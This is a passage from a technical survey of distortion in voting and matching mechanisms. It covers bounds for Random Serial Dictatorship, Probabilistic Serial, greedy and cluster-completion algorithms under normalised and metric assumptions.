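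A difference in welfare doesn't depend on K. The gap between b and a is 0.5 per voter in the first election of the table and 0.1 in the second, whether the numbers are costs or utilities. Kahng and Kehne argue in *Worst-Case Voting When the Stakes Are High* that this additive measure is more appropriate than a ratio when some alternative may offer very high welfare. The measure still requires a common unit, since doubling all utilities doubles the difference.

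### Utilities from shared attributes

Ge and colleagues combined utilities with a different kind of geometry, in which d attributes describe every candidate and every voter. A candidate's vector c shows how much of each attribute the candidate has, and a voter's vector v shows how much the voter values each. The voter's utility is the inner product of the two,

$$u_v(c)=v_1c_1+v_2c_2+\dots+v_dc_d.$$

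For example, a voter with the vector (0.8, 0.2) has utility 0.74 for a candidate with the vector (0.9, 0.1) and 0.5 for one with (0.5, 0.5). The paper is motivated by training language models on people's rankings of possible responses. There are so many possible responses that a bound depending on m would be of little use.

Multiplying a voter's vector by any positive number leaves the voter's ranking unchanged, so this geometry, unlike a metric, does not put voters on a common scale. Ge and colleagues therefore normalise the vectors, requiring each to have non-negative entries that add up to 1. They also assume that every voter's vector is a weighted average of the candidates' vectors, which rules out voters who get no utility from any candidate.

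Unit-sum utilities are the special case with d candidates, each with a single attribute that no other candidate has. The unit-sum lower bounds therefore also apply here, with d in place of m.

| What the rule knows | Randomised rules | Deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and candidates' vectors | order √d | between orders d² and d³ |
| Rankings only | at most order d | no upper bound in d known |

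The d³ bound comes from a rule that shortlists the strongest candidate on each attribute, then holds a plurality vote among them. Every voter gives some attribute a weight of at least 1/d. The voter's vector is an average of the candidates' vectors, so the shortlisted candidate for that attribute scores at least 1/d on it and is worth at least 1/d² to the voter. The shortlist has at most d candidates, so the winner is the shortlist favourite of at least n/d voters and has welfare of at least n/d³. No candidate's welfare exceeds n, so the distortion is at most d³.

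The shortlist is necessary because many identical candidates can split the vote. Without it, Plurality's distortion is of order min(n, m)·d. The harmonic rule has no bound in terms of d, since adding copies of bad candidates raises the probability of electing one of them. Adding a copy of a candidate changes which utilities are possible for the others under the unit-sum assumption, but not with attribute vectors, so duplicates don't affect a bound in d.

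The best lottery adapts the Stable Lottery Rule by using committees of √d members and replacing the uniform choice among all candidates with a different lottery. This replacement lottery makes the average candidate as close as possible, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, to one with an equal amount of every attribute. The replacement lottery guarantees every voter an expected utility of at least 1/d, however many candidates there are, and the full rule loses at most a factor of 2√d.

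Ge and colleagues note that the cost, defined as 1 minus the utility, satisfies the triangle inequality here too. Plurality Veto therefore keeps total cost within a factor of 3 of the optimum for any number of attributes d, although no deterministic rule can guarantee a welfare distortion below order d².

The worst-case distortion was calculated for particular sets of ballots, using samples of 100 people's film ratings and a survey of 100 people's opinions on abortion. It fell as the number of attributes, d, rose, even though the lower bounds over all possible elections increase with d.

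## What do the assumptions change when a matching should have the highest total value?

With arbitrary values, every ordinal mechanism for matching n agents has a distortion of at least about n. Suppose all the agents submit the same ranking, with item x at the top. Under any mechanism, at least one agent gets x with probability at most 1/n. If this agent values x at 1 and all other values are close to zero, the best matching is worth about 1, while the mechanism's expected total is at most about 1/n. Deterministic mechanisms have infinite distortion, as in the earlier example with two agents.

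Random Serial Dictatorship, in which agents choose items in a random order, does guarantee 1/n. Each agent chooses first with probability 1/n and then gets their favourite, which they value at least as much as their item in the best matching. With vᵢ(j) for agent i's value for item j,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SW}]\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_i\max_j v_i(j)\ \ge\ \frac{\text{best total}}{n}.$$

A matching drawn uniformly at random has the same guarantee, because it gives each agent the item they would get in the best matching with probability 1/n. As in voting, a mechanism that ignores the rankings does as well in the worst case as any that uses them.

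Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2011), in *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, concluded that nothing meaningful can be said about Random Serial Dictatorship if utilities are arbitrary, since one agent's value for one item may make up the whole optimum. One alternative they considered was to assume that every agent's kth choice is worth (n − k + 1)/n. The agent who chooses in round t then gets their tth choice or better, so the total is at least (n + 1)/2. No matching is worth more than n, so any order of choosing achieves more than half of the optimum. But this assumption fixes both the scale and the shape of everyone's values, so the values can be calculated from the rankings, and any remaining loss comes from letting agents choose in turn.

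### Random Serial Dictatorship with normalised values

Normalisation leaves the shape of each agent's values unknown but still reduces distortion considerably. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that Random Serial Dictatorship has distortion of order √n under both unit-sum and unit-range values.

The proof combines two lower bounds on the mechanism's expected total. One is that the expected total is always at least 1. Under unit-range, the first agent to choose gets an item worth 1. Under unit-sum, each agent is among the first t to choose with probability t/n, and then gets one of their top t items. On average, they therefore do at least as well as with a random item, which has an expected value of 1/n, so the expected values of the n agents add up to at least 1.

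The other bound applies when the best matching is worth much more than 1. For unit-range values, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues first show that the worst cases have all values close to 0 or 1. This is because an ordinal mechanism's output stays the same when a block of an agent's intermediate values moves up or down without changing the ranking, and one of the two moves never improves the ratio.

Suppose, then, that the best matching gives k agents an item they value at 1. Each of these agents stays in play until they choose or someone else takes their item. An agent who chooses while in play gets a value of 1. Each choice removes at most two agents from play, namely the one choosing and the one whose item they take. After t choices, at least k − 2t agents are still in play, so the next agent to choose is one of them with probability at least (k − 2t)/n. Adding up the rounds gives

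$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SW}]\ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}\frac{k-2t}{n}\ \ge\ \frac{k^2}{4n}.$$

The best total is k, so the loss is at most a factor of k by the first bound and 4n/k by the second. The smaller of these is at most 2√n. With 100 agents, both bounds give a factor of 20 when k = 20.

Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2018), in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, proved a stronger version of the second bound. If no value exceeds 1 and the best total is OPT, Random Serial Dictatorship achieves at least OPT²/(en), where e is about 2.718. Since it also achieves a total of at least 1 under either normalisation, it loses at most a factor of √(en), or about 1.65√n.

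Neither bound holds when values are arbitrary, because the first agent to choose may value everything at almost zero, and a single agent who drops out may have accounted for nearly all the value.

### Why no ordinal mechanism does better than order √n

Suppose 100 agents with unit-range values all submit the same ranking. The first agent values only the top item at 1, the second values the top two at 1, and so on up to the tenth, who values the top ten at 1. The other 90 agents value only the top item at 1, and all remaining values are about 0. The best matching gives the top ten items, in order, to the first ten agents and is worth 10. If we assign these sets of values to the agents at random, each item goes to an agent with a random set of values, whatever the mechanism does. The expected total is then (1 + 2 + … + 10 + 90)/100 = 1.45, so for some assignment the mechanism loses at least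 a factor of about 6.9.

In an example with unit-sum values, the 100 agents form ten groups of ten. The agents in a group share a ranking, each group has a different favourite item, and everyone ranks the ten favourites above all other items. One agent in each group values the group's favourite at 1, while the other nine value each of the ten favourites at 1/10. The best matching is worth 10. The rankings don't show which agent in a group has the high value, so in the worst case that agent gets the favourite with a probability of at most 1/10. These ten agents therefore contribute at most 1 in total on average. The other 90 also contribute at most 1, because they value only the ten favourites, at 1/10 each. The expected total is at most 2, so the loss is at least a factor of 5.

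Deterministic mechanisms do much worse under unit-sum. A mechanism that gives at least one agent their favourite item guarantees a total value of at least 1/n, and no matching is worth more than n, so the distortion is at most n². *A Few Queries Go a Long Way* (2020) proves that no deterministic mechanism can improve on this order. Suppose ten agents all rank item a first, and each of five pairs of agents shares a different second choice. The agent who gets a may value all ten items equally, at 1/10 each. At least four pairs include an agent who gets neither a nor their second choice, and this agent may value each of those two items at 1/2. Agents who get their second choice may value only a. The mechanism's matching is then worth 1/10, while giving the four agents their second choices is worth 2, which is 20 times as much.

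Under unit-range, giving one agent their favourite guarantees a total of at least 1, so the distortion is at most n. It can reach n − 1 if all agents submit the same ranking. One agent gets the top item, and each of the others may value every item ranked above their own at 1 and the rest at 0. The mechanism's matching is then worth 1, but giving each of these other agents the item ranked just above their own would be worth n − 1.

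The table gives the order of growth for the best ordinal mechanism of each kind.

| Values | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | infinite | n |
| Unit-range | n | √n |
| Unit-sum | n² | √n |

Distortion that grows more slowly than n therefore requires both randomisation and normalisation. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) points this out, then shows that two value queries per agent can replace both.

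Requiring truthfulness does not worsen the order of distortion in matching, because Random Serial Dictatorship is truthful and already has the best order an ordinal mechanism can have. In voting under unit-range values, by contrast, truthful rules have a worse order of distortion than the best rule. *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015) extended the matching result to Probabilistic Serial, in which agents simultaneously consume their favourite remaining items at equal speed, and the share of an item an agent consumes becomes their probability of getting it. Agents can sometimes gain by misreporting, but the loss is still of order √n in every equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of reports from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

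### How typical are these losses?

In the unit-range example, a strict ranking forces the 90 agents who want only the top item to order the rest too, so once the top item has gone they take the second, third and later items. The ten agents who value those items then miss out. This problem largely disappears if all values are 0 or 1 and agents choose at random among items they value equally. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that Random Serial Dictatorship then achieves at least a third of the optimum for any n.

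The bad examples also depend on many agents wanting the same few items. Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen (2026), in *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms*, instead drew each agent's values at random, with every item equally likely to be the agent's favourite. An ordinal mechanism can then give every agent their favourite with probability at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Its expected total is within a factor of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, of the best, and no ordinal mechanism can guarantee a smaller factor. The agents' distributions may differ, and the mechanism need not know them. The values need not be normalised, because each agent gets at least 63% of their favourite's value in expectation, even if another agent has a million times as much at stake.

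### When both partners share the value

In other matching problems, agents are matched with each other, as when a teacher pairs students for a project. In *Blind, Greedy, and Random*, Anshelevich and Sekar (2018) give each pair of agents a and b a hidden value w(a, b), which both agents use to rank potential partners. The aim is to pair everyone up so that the total value is as high as possible.

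A greedy algorithm repeatedly matches two agents who are each other's favourite among those still unmatched. Such a pair always exists, because the two agents in the most valuable remaining pair are each other's favourite. The algorithm can find a pair from rankings alone by starting with any agent, moving to that agent's favourite, then to the favourite's favourite, and so on. Each step gives a pair at least as valuable as the one before, so the chain ends at two mutual favourites or in a loop of equally valuable pairs, any of which the algorithm can match.

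This algorithm achieves at least half of the best total, even when values are arbitrary and need not satisfy the triangle inequality. For any pair (a, b) in the best matching, let a be the member the algorithm matches first, and let c be its partner. Since b was still available, w(a, c) ≥ w(a, b), and we assign (a, b) to the greedy pair (a, c). Each greedy pair has two members, so at most two of the best pairs are assigned to it. The best total is therefore at most twice the greedy total.

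The result differs from one-sided matching because the rankings now compare values across people. If agents a and b are worth a million as a pair, each ranks the other above any partner with whom the pair would be worth less. In one-sided matching, agents rank items, but no ranking orders the agents by how much they value a given item. With such rankings, the greedy algorithm would guarantee half of the optimum there too. So shared values can replace both normalisation and a metric, and the algorithm does not need randomisation.

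The two partners have to value their match equally. If their values can differ, everyone on one side might value all partners at zero, which brings back the one-sided problem. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) finds that, when partners can have different values, every deterministic ordinal algorithm that must produce a stable matching has unbounded distortion. A matching is stable if no two agents would both rather be with each other than with their partners.

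The guarantee also depends on matching everyone. Suppose 200 agents form 100 pairs of mutual favourites, but the algorithm can choose only one pair. If one pair is worth 1 and all others are worth almost nothing, the rankings do not show which pair to choose, and even a lottery can achieve only about a hundredth of the best value on average. When everyone has to be matched, the greedy algorithm eventually selects the valuable pair.

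### What a metric adds

Anshelevich and Sekar also studied values that satisfy the triangle inequality, w(x, y) ≤ w(x, z) + w(z, y). Here distance is desirable, unlike in the metric model of voting. It might measure how much two students' skills differ when the teacher wants diverse teams. The inequality also holds in friendship networks where any two people's friendship is worth at least a third of the combined value of their friendships with any third person.

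With a metric, a random matching achieves at least half of the optimum in expectation. By the triangle inequality, the value of a pair (x, y) is at most the value of (x, z) plus that of (z, y), for every agent z. Summing over all N agents z shows that N times the value of (x, y) is at most the total value of all pairs containing x plus that of all pairs containing y. The best matching contains each agent once, so summing over its pairs gives N · OPT ≤ 2W, where OPT is its value and W is the total value of all possible pairs. A random matching includes each pair with probability 1/(N − 1), so its expected value is W/(N − 1), which is more than OPT/2. Without a metric, one pair could hold all the value, and a random matching would include it with probability only 1/(N − 1).

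The greedy algorithm thus needs rankings but no metric, while the random matching needs a metric but no rankings. Anshelevich and Sekar combined the two to reduce the distortion from 2 to 1.6. Their algorithm runs the greedy procedure until it has matched two-thirds of the agents. By the triangle inequality, each greedy pair is worth at least half as much as any pair still available, which is enough to show that these pairs alone secure OPT/2. The algorithm then flips a coin between two ways of matching the remaining third:

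- It matches the remaining agents with each other at random.
- It breaks up a random half of the greedy pairs and matches the agents this frees with the remaining agents at random.

Let R be the expected value of a random matching among the remaining agents. The first option has an expected total of at least OPT/2 + R. If R is small, the triangle inequality implies that the remaining agents must have high values with the agents already matched. The second option keeps at least OPT/4 from the greedy pairs and gains at least OPT/2 − R from the new ones. The average is

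$$\frac12\left[\left(\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}2+R\right)+\left(\frac{3\,\mathrm{OPT}}4-R\right)\right]=\frac58\,\mathrm{OPT},$$

which is a distortion of 8/5. The coin flip is necessary because the algorithm does not know R and so cannot tell which option is better.

An example with four agents shows why a metric helps. Agent a ranks b ≻ c ≻ d, agent b ranks a ≻ d ≻ c, agent c ranks a ≻ b ≻ d, and agent d ranks b ≻ a ≻ c. All three sets of values below fit these rankings, and the first two also satisfy the triangle inequality.

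| Values of the pairs | Total for ab and cd | Total for ac and bd |
|---|---|---|
| cd worth 0, all others worth 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ab worth 2, all others worth 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ab worth 1, all others worth 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without a metric, the last row forces a deterministic algorithm to match a with b, which loses a factor of 2 in the first row. The greedy algorithm is therefore the best possible deterministic one. A metric rules out the last row, so the algorithm can choose ac and bd and lose at most a factor of 1.5 in this table. The best lottery over the two matchings loses a factor of 1.5 without a metric and 1.25 with one. Using eight agents, Anshelevich and Sekar raised the lower bound for lotteries without a metric to 5/3, and they conjecture that larger examples would raise it to 2.

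The 1.6-distortion algorithm is not truthful, because agents can gain by misreporting when its greedy stage stops early. The greedy stage is truthful when run to the end. In *Truthful Mechanisms for Matching and Clustering in an Ordinal World*, Anshelevich and Sekar (2016) mixed truthful procedures to obtain a distortion of about 1.76.

### Matching between two groups

The greedy algorithm still guarantees half of the optimum when every pair must have one member from each of two groups, such as applicants and employers. A random matching guarantees only a third with a metric, because comparing pairs now requires the quadrilateral inequality:

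$$w(x,y)\ \le\ w(x,b)+w(a,b)+w(a,y).$$

Averaged over all a and b, the right-hand side is the average value of x's pairs, plus the average value of all pairs, plus the average value of y's pairs. Summing this over the pairs (x, y) in the best matching gives three times the expected value of a random matching.

*Tradeoffs Between Information and Ordinal Approximation for Bipartite Matching* (Anshelevich and Zhu, 2017) measures how much each kind of ordinal information improves on this factor of 3.

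| Information | Distortion with a metric |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Rankings by one group | 1 + √2, about 2.41 |
| Rankings by both groups | 1.8 |
| Order of all pairs by value | 5/3, about 1.67 |

The second row is Random Serial Dictatorship, whose distortion no longer grows with n, even though only one group submits rankings. Suppose again that everyone's favourite is item x, one agent values it at a million, and that agent values everything else at zero. By the inequality, any other agent's values for x and for any other item must add up to at least a million. Since this agent prefers x, they value it at 500,000 or more, so whoever gets x contributes at least half a million. With a desirable distance, a metric thus rules out the example that defeated every ordinal mechanism at the start of the section. (It does not give a constant when the aim is the lowest total distance, for which *Metric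 Facility Assignment with Partial Information* (2026) cites a lower bound of order log n.)

To prove the bound of 1 + √2, Anshelevich and Zhu consider two cases before each choice. If the worst matching of the remaining agents and items is worth at least 1/(1 + √2) of the best, any matching of them is within the bound. Otherwise, the value of the best remaining matching falls by at most 1 + √2 times the expected value of the next choice. The constant c = 1 + √2 solves c = 2 + 1/c, where 1/c is the upper limit on the worst matching's value as a fraction of the best in the second case.

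Anshelevich and Zhu also replaced the metric with a limit on how much values can differ. If the highest value any agent has for any item is at most β times the lowest, Random Serial Dictatorship has distortion at most √(β − 3/4) + 1/2. This is about 3.5 for β = 10 and 10.5 for β = 100, however many agents there are. The limit applies across agents as well as within each agent's values, so it restricts both scale and shape. It also rules out values of zero, which both normalisations allow.

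## What does a metric change when a matching should have the lowest total distance?

With arbitrary costs, even lotteries have infinite distortion in matching, as they do in voting. Suppose two agents both rank item x above item y. Agent 1 may have a cost of 0 for both items, while agent 2 has a cost of 0 for x and 1 for y. The lowest total cost is 0, and a mechanism achieves it only if it always gives x to agent 2. If the agents' costs were swapped, the rankings would be the same, but x would always have to go to agent 1. No mechanism can do both, so every mechanism has infinite distortion in at least one of the two cases. As in voting, a metric rules this out, because agent 1's zero costs would put x and y in the same place, and agent 2 would then have the same cost for both.

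A metric makes finite distortion possible. With two agents, the best deterministic mechanism has distortion 3, as in a two-way election. In voting, this value stays at 3 for any number of voters and alternatives, but in matching the distortion of every mechanism grows with the number of agents.

### A cascade of displaced agents

Suppose four agents stand on a line at 1, 2, 4 and 8. Three items are at 2, 4 and 8, and the fourth is just to the left of 0, at −ε. The best matching gives the agent at 1 the item at −ε and everyone else the item where they stand, for a total distance of 1 + ε.

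Under Serial Dictatorship, agents take turns in a fixed order, and each takes the nearest remaining item. If they choose from left to right, the result is as follows.

| Agent at | Takes the item at | Distance | Distance to the item at −ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + ε |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 + ε |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 + ε |
| 8 | −ε | 8 + ε | 8 + ε |

The total is 15 + ε, about 15 times the optimum. The first agent saves only ε by taking the item at 2, but every other agent then loses, in turn, the item at their own location. With n agents, the ratio of the total to the optimum approaches 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a million for 20 agents.

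*Truthful Facility Assignment with Resource Augmentation* (Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2016) proved that Serial Dictatorship never does worse than this. To see why, we can trace a route from an agent who is about to choose to a free item. The route starts by going to the agent's item in the best matching. If that item is taken, the route continues to the agent who took it, then to that agent's item in the best matching, and so on until it reaches a free item. It uses each distance in the best matching, and each distance that agents have already incurred, at most once. The agent's nearest free item is therefore no farther away than the best total plus the total so far. Each choice at most doubles this sum, so after n choices it is at most 2ⁿ times the best total.

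Voting has no such cascade because all voters share the winner, so one voter's choice doesn't take an alternative away from another. If the winner is at distance D from the optimum, no voter is more than D farther from the winner than from the optimum. In the matching example, each displaced agent takes the next agent's item, and the distances double at every step.

Spare capacity makes the cascade much less harmful. Caragiannis and colleagues gave Serial Dictatorship extra copies of each item and compared its matching with the best one possible without them. With two copies of each item, the worst loss for n agents falls from 2ⁿ − 1 to log₂(n + 1), which is 10 for 1,023 agents. With g ≥ 3 copies, it is g/(g − 2), which is 3 for three copies and 1.25 for ten.

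### Choosing in a random order

In the four-agent example, a random order makes a long cascade unlikely. The agent at 2 loses their item only if the agent at 1 chooses first, which has probability 1/2. The agent at 4 loses theirs only if the first three agents choose from left to right, and the agent at 8 only if all four do. The expected total, ignoring ε, is

$$1+2\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot\tfrac16+8\cdot\tfrac1{24}=3.$$

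If we extend the line to more agents, the expected total stays below 3.2.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that Random Serial Dictatorship has distortion at most n in every metric. The proof is by induction on the number of agents. Let dᵢ be agent i's distance to the nearest item and OPT the best total. If agent i chooses first and takes that item, the best total for the remaining agents and items is at most OPT + dᵢ, because whoever should have had the item can take agent i's item from the best matching instead. Assuming the bound of n − 1 for the remaining agents, the expected total is at most

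$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[d_i+(n-1)(\mathrm{OPT}+d_i)\Big]=(n-1)\,\mathrm{OPT}+\sum_i d_i\ \le\ n\,\mathrm{OPT}.$$

The last step holds because no matching can give an agent an item closer than dᵢ.

### Why no constant bound is possible

Anari and colleagues proved that every mechanism, randomised or not, has distortion of at least order log n. Their example resembles the bracket of a knockout tournament. With eight agents as the players, there is one item at each of the seven games and an eighth above the final. The agents in any section of the bracket prefer the section's items to the item just above it, and prefer that item to all the others. Every section has one more agent than items, so at least one agent must get an item from outside, but the rankings don't show which agent it should be.

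For any agent a, these rankings fit a metric in which a is at distance 1 from every item. Each other agent is at distance 0 from the items in the largest section that contains that agent but not a, and from the item just above that section. The agent is at distance 2 from all other items. In the best matching, a gets the item above the final, and the total distance is 1.

To find a bad choice of *a* for a given matching, we start with the agent who gets the item above the final and look for *a* in the other half of the bracket. Some agent in that half must get an item from outside it, so we next look in the quarter within that half that does not contain this agent, and continue until one agent is left. If that agent is *a*, one agent at every level of the bracket is at distance 2 from their item. The total distance is 7 for eight agents and 21 for 1,024. With a lottery, the same argument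 shows that the expected loss at each level is at least half as large, so the expected total for 1,024 agents is at least 11.

This construction does not fit on a line. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Matching on the Line* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2025) gives a deterministic mechanism that uses only rankings and has distortion 3 when all agents and items lie on a line. The mechanism selects a set of items whose left-to-right order the rankings determine, up to reversal. It uses this order to line up the agents too, matches these items to agents in order, and assigns the rest arbitrarily.

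No deterministic mechanism can do better than 3 on a line. Suppose all agents rank the items identically. The last-ranked item may be at 2 and any one agent at 1, with all other items and agents at 0. The total distance is 1 if the agent at 1 gets the last-ranked item, and 3 if any other agent does. A lottery can lower the loss to 3 − 2/n at best, because some agent gets that item with probability at most 1/n, and that agent may be the one at 1. The line is much easier than general metrics in matching, whereas for deterministic voting rules it is as hard as any metric.

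Anshelevich and Zhu showed in 2021 that a mechanism can also have distortion 3 in every metric if it knows the distances between the items. It places each agent at their favourite item and finds the best matching for those locations. The general problem is therefore hard largely because the mechanism does not know the distances between items. *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information* replaces rankings with approvals, in which each agent names all items at most 1 + √2 times as far away as their nearest. Approvals and item distances together give a distortion of 1 + √2, about 2.41, in any metric, although neither alone gives a finite bound.

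### Deterministic mechanisms: clusters and thin matchings

Before 2023, the best known guarantee for a deterministic mechanism was Serial Dictatorship's 2ⁿ − 1. Anari and colleagues reduced it to order n² with RepMatch, which groups agents who are likely to be close together. Each agent starts as a cluster of one. The representative of a cluster of s agents claims their own s favourite items. If two representatives claim the same item, they must be fairly close together, so their clusters merge and keep one of the two as representative. Once no claims overlap, the members of each cluster divide their representative's items arbitrarily.

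Suppose a cluster has s agents, whose distances in the best matching add up to c. Anari and colleagues show that every member of the cluster, and every item the representative claims, is within sc of the representative. Each member therefore gets an item at most 2sc away, so the cluster's total is at most 2s²c. Since s ≤ n, adding up the clusters gives a distortion of at most 2n².

Another approach is to compute the probability that Random Serial Dictatorship makes each pair, then convert these probabilities into a single matching. The pairs with a probability of at least 1/n² always contain a complete matching, and its total distance is at most n² times the lottery's expected total distance. Since the lottery's expected total distance may itself be up to n times the minimum, this approach only guarantees a total distance of at most n³ times the minimum.

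Anari and colleagues suggested looking for a thin matching instead. A matching is β-thin if, however the agents and items are divided into two camps, the number of matched pairs split between the camps is at most β times the expected number under the lottery. Any metric is a weighted sum of such divisions, up to a factor of order log n, so a β-thin matching's total distance is at most order β log n times the lottery's expected total distance in every metric.

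*On Thin Perfect Matchings up to Polylogarithmic Factors* (Haqi and Oveis Gharan, 2026) proved that a thin matching always exists with β of order log n · log log n. Any lottery with distortion D can therefore be turned into a deterministic mechanism with distortion of order D · log²n · log log n. For Random Serial Dictatorship, the resulting deterministic guarantee is worse than n by only a polylogarithmic factor.

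The deterministic matching may include pairs that the lottery never chooses, which is sometimes necessary to keep the total distance low. Suppose there are n couples, each consisting of an agent and an item in the same place, plus a spare agent and a spare item. The lottery picks one couple at random, gives its item to the spare agent and gives the spare item to its agent. If one couple is at distance 1 from all the other agents and items, which share a location, the lottery's expected total distance is only 2/n, because it rarely breaks up that couple. A deterministic mechanism limited to the lottery's pairs must break up some couple. If it breaks up the distant one, the total distance is 2, or n times as much. Matching the spare agent with the spare item avoids this, but the lottery never chooses that pair.

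### Random Serial Dictatorship and Probabilistic Serial

Random Serial Dictatorship had the best known guarantee for a decade, but it was unclear whether its distortion grew as fast as n. Caragiannis and colleagues made a long cascade likely in a random order by placing a group of agents and items at each point on the line, with larger groups further to the right. If the total number of agents grows fourfold from one point to the next, the cascade continues with probability 3/4 at each step while the distance doubles. The expected total distance therefore grows by a factor of 3/2 whenever n grows by a factor of 4, which gives a lower bound of order n^0.29.

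In November 2026, Charikar, Haqi and colleagues almost closed this gap in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*. They replaced the line with a branching network, in which displaced agents from several locations can take the items at the next one, so the cascade no longer depends on a single route. They removed locations that contribute little and adjusted the sizes of the others so that, on average, at least one agent at the deepest level must take an item far away. In this example, Random Serial Dictatorship has distortion of order n/√log n, so the simple upper bound of n is nearly exact.

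Probabilistic Serial, in which agents gradually consume their favourite remaining items, does far worse. On the original line, the agent at 4 loses their item with probability 1/4 and then travels a distance of 4, while the agent at 8 loses theirs with probability 1/8 and then travels 8. Each agent's expected distance is about 1, so the total distance exceeds the minimum by a factor of about n. Charikar and colleagues modified the example by putting two locations at each intermediate distance. The displaced agents then start on the next items at staggered times, and the last agent's probability of getting the far-left item is multiplied by 5/9 per layer instead of 1/2. The distance still doubles, so the last agent's expected distance grows by a factor of 10/9 per layer.

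With two agents per layer, the distortion is of order (10/9)^(n/2), and Charikar and colleagues proved that the distortion of Probabilistic Serial never exceeds this order. In the example with 200 agents, Probabilistic Serial gives a total distance about 490,000 times the lowest possible, whereas Random Serial Dictatorship gives at most 200 times the lowest. This difference is surprising because the two mechanisms give nearly the same probabilities when there are many copies of every agent and item. Both also have distortion of order √n under normalised values.

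Almost all the loss from Probabilistic Serial arises at the end. If the process runs from time 0 to time 1, the total distance accumulated by time t is at most t/(1 − t) times the optimum, or at most 99 times at t = 0.99. Stopping at time 1 − 1/(2n) and completing the assignment with probabilities at most twice those reached by then reduces the distortion to at most 4n − 2.

### Cluster completion

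Random Serial Dictatorship also adds most of its total distance late. Anari and colleagues proved that if it stops with k agents unmatched, its expected total distance is at most (n − k)/(k + 1) times the optimum. With 1,000 agents, the expected total distance for the first 900 is at most about 9 times that of the best complete matching. The problem is then to match the last 100 agents without sending them to the distant items that nobody else wanted.

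The cluster completion method of Charikar and colleagues prepares a fallback for every agent:

1. A randomised version of RepMatch divides the agents and items into clusters, each with as many items as agents.
2. Random Serial Dictatorship runs until k agents remain.
3. Each remaining agent takes an item in their own cluster. If its current owner comes from another cluster, the owner moves to an item in that cluster, and so on until someone reaches a free item.

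Step 3 can always use a chain that visits each cluster at most once. Each chain therefore adds at most W to the total distance, where W is the sum of the largest agent–item distances in the clusters.

To estimate W, suppose two clusters of equal size each have radius x, measured from their representatives. If they claim a common item, their representatives are at most 2x apart, so the merged cluster has radius at most 3x. The merge therefore raises the sum of their radii from 2x to at most 3x, a factor of at most 3/2. Doubling the cluster size about log₂n times raises the sum of the radii by a factor of at most n^θ, where θ = log₂(3/2), or about 0.585. If the clusters differ in size, the mechanism chooses the new representative at random, with the larger cluster's representative more likely to be chosen, and the same bound holds on average.

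The expected value of W is at most 2n^θ times the optimum, so the complete mechanism has distortion at most

$$\frac{n-k}{k+1}+2k\,n^{\theta}.$$

Stopping earlier reduces the first term but leaves more agents for step 3. The best trade-off is to set k to order n^0.21, which gives a distortion of order n^0.79. This was the first bound to grow more slowly than n, although the improvement is modest for small markets. With 1,000 agents and k = 2, the formula gives about 560, compared with 1,000 for Random Serial Dictatorship. With a million agents, it gives about 154,000.

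Thin matchings turn this into a deterministic mechanism and add only logarithmic factors of loss. Charikar and colleagues credit GPT-6 Astra with developing the cluster completion algorithm from their suggestion to complete a partial matching, and with producing the branching construction. A large gap remains between n^0.79 and the lower bound of order log n.

### The cost of truthfulness

Random Serial Dictatorship is truthful, but cluster completion is not known to be. Charikar and colleagues proved that every truthful mechanism, even a randomised one, has distortion of at least 2^(c√log n) for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any positive power of n.

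Their proof puts groups of agents at 1, 2, 4 and so on, each much larger than the one before, with the usual item near 0. An agent in one group can pretend to belong to the next. A mechanism with low distortion must give nearly everyone in that larger group an item at the group's location, so the agent who pretends almost certainly gets one too, and prefers it to the item near 0. A truthful mechanism must remove this incentive, so it can rarely give the item near 0 to anyone who could pretend to belong to a larger group. That item then usually goes to someone in the last group, which is farthest from it.

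The bound is much higher for deterministic truthful mechanisms. Anari and colleagues showed that mechanisms based on Deferred Acceptance, which many school systems use, can produce a matching whose total distance is 2ⁿ − 1 times the lowest possible. In these mechanisms, agents apply to items in order of preference, and a fixed priority list for each item determines which applicant keeps it. Charikar and colleagues extended the bound to every deterministic truthful mechanism that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other matching would make some agents better off without making others worse off. Pareto optimality is a mild requirement here, since any such improvement would also lower the total distance.

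With metric distances, unlike with normalised values, Random Serial Dictatorship does not have the best possible order of distortion, so requiring truthfulness may increase the distortion. Charikar and colleagues conjecture that no truthful mechanism that always produces a Pareto optimal matching can do much better than order n. If they are right, the distortion would increase by a factor of at least a power of n.

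### The largest distance instead of the total

A matching with the lowest total distance can still give one person a very long journey. Suppose ten pupils live at kilometres 0 to 9 along a road, and ten schools with one place each are at kilometres 1 to 10. If every pupil goes to the next school along, each travels 1 km and the total is 10 km. If the pupil at 0 goes to the school at 10 and everyone else goes to the school where they live, the total is also 10 km, but one pupil travels all of it. Both matchings have the lowest possible total, but the longest journey is ten times as long in the second.

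In voting, a rule's distortion for the largest cost is at most 2 more than its distortion for the total cost. *Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences* shows that in matching the two distortions can differ by a factor of order n in either direction. Even so, a version of RepMatch that always keeps the larger cluster's representative has distortion of order n^1.58 for the largest distance and n² for the total. Its distortion for the sum of the k largest distances is also at most of order n², for every k.

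No mechanism can guarantee a distortion below 7 for the largest distance. The tournament construction gives no stronger bound for this objective, so a constant guarantee may still be possible. The lower bound of order log n rules out a constant guarantee for the total distance. On a line, the mechanism of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues produces a single matching with distortion 3 for the total distance, the largest distance and the sum of the k largest distances.

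## What should be used when it is unknown which assumption holds?

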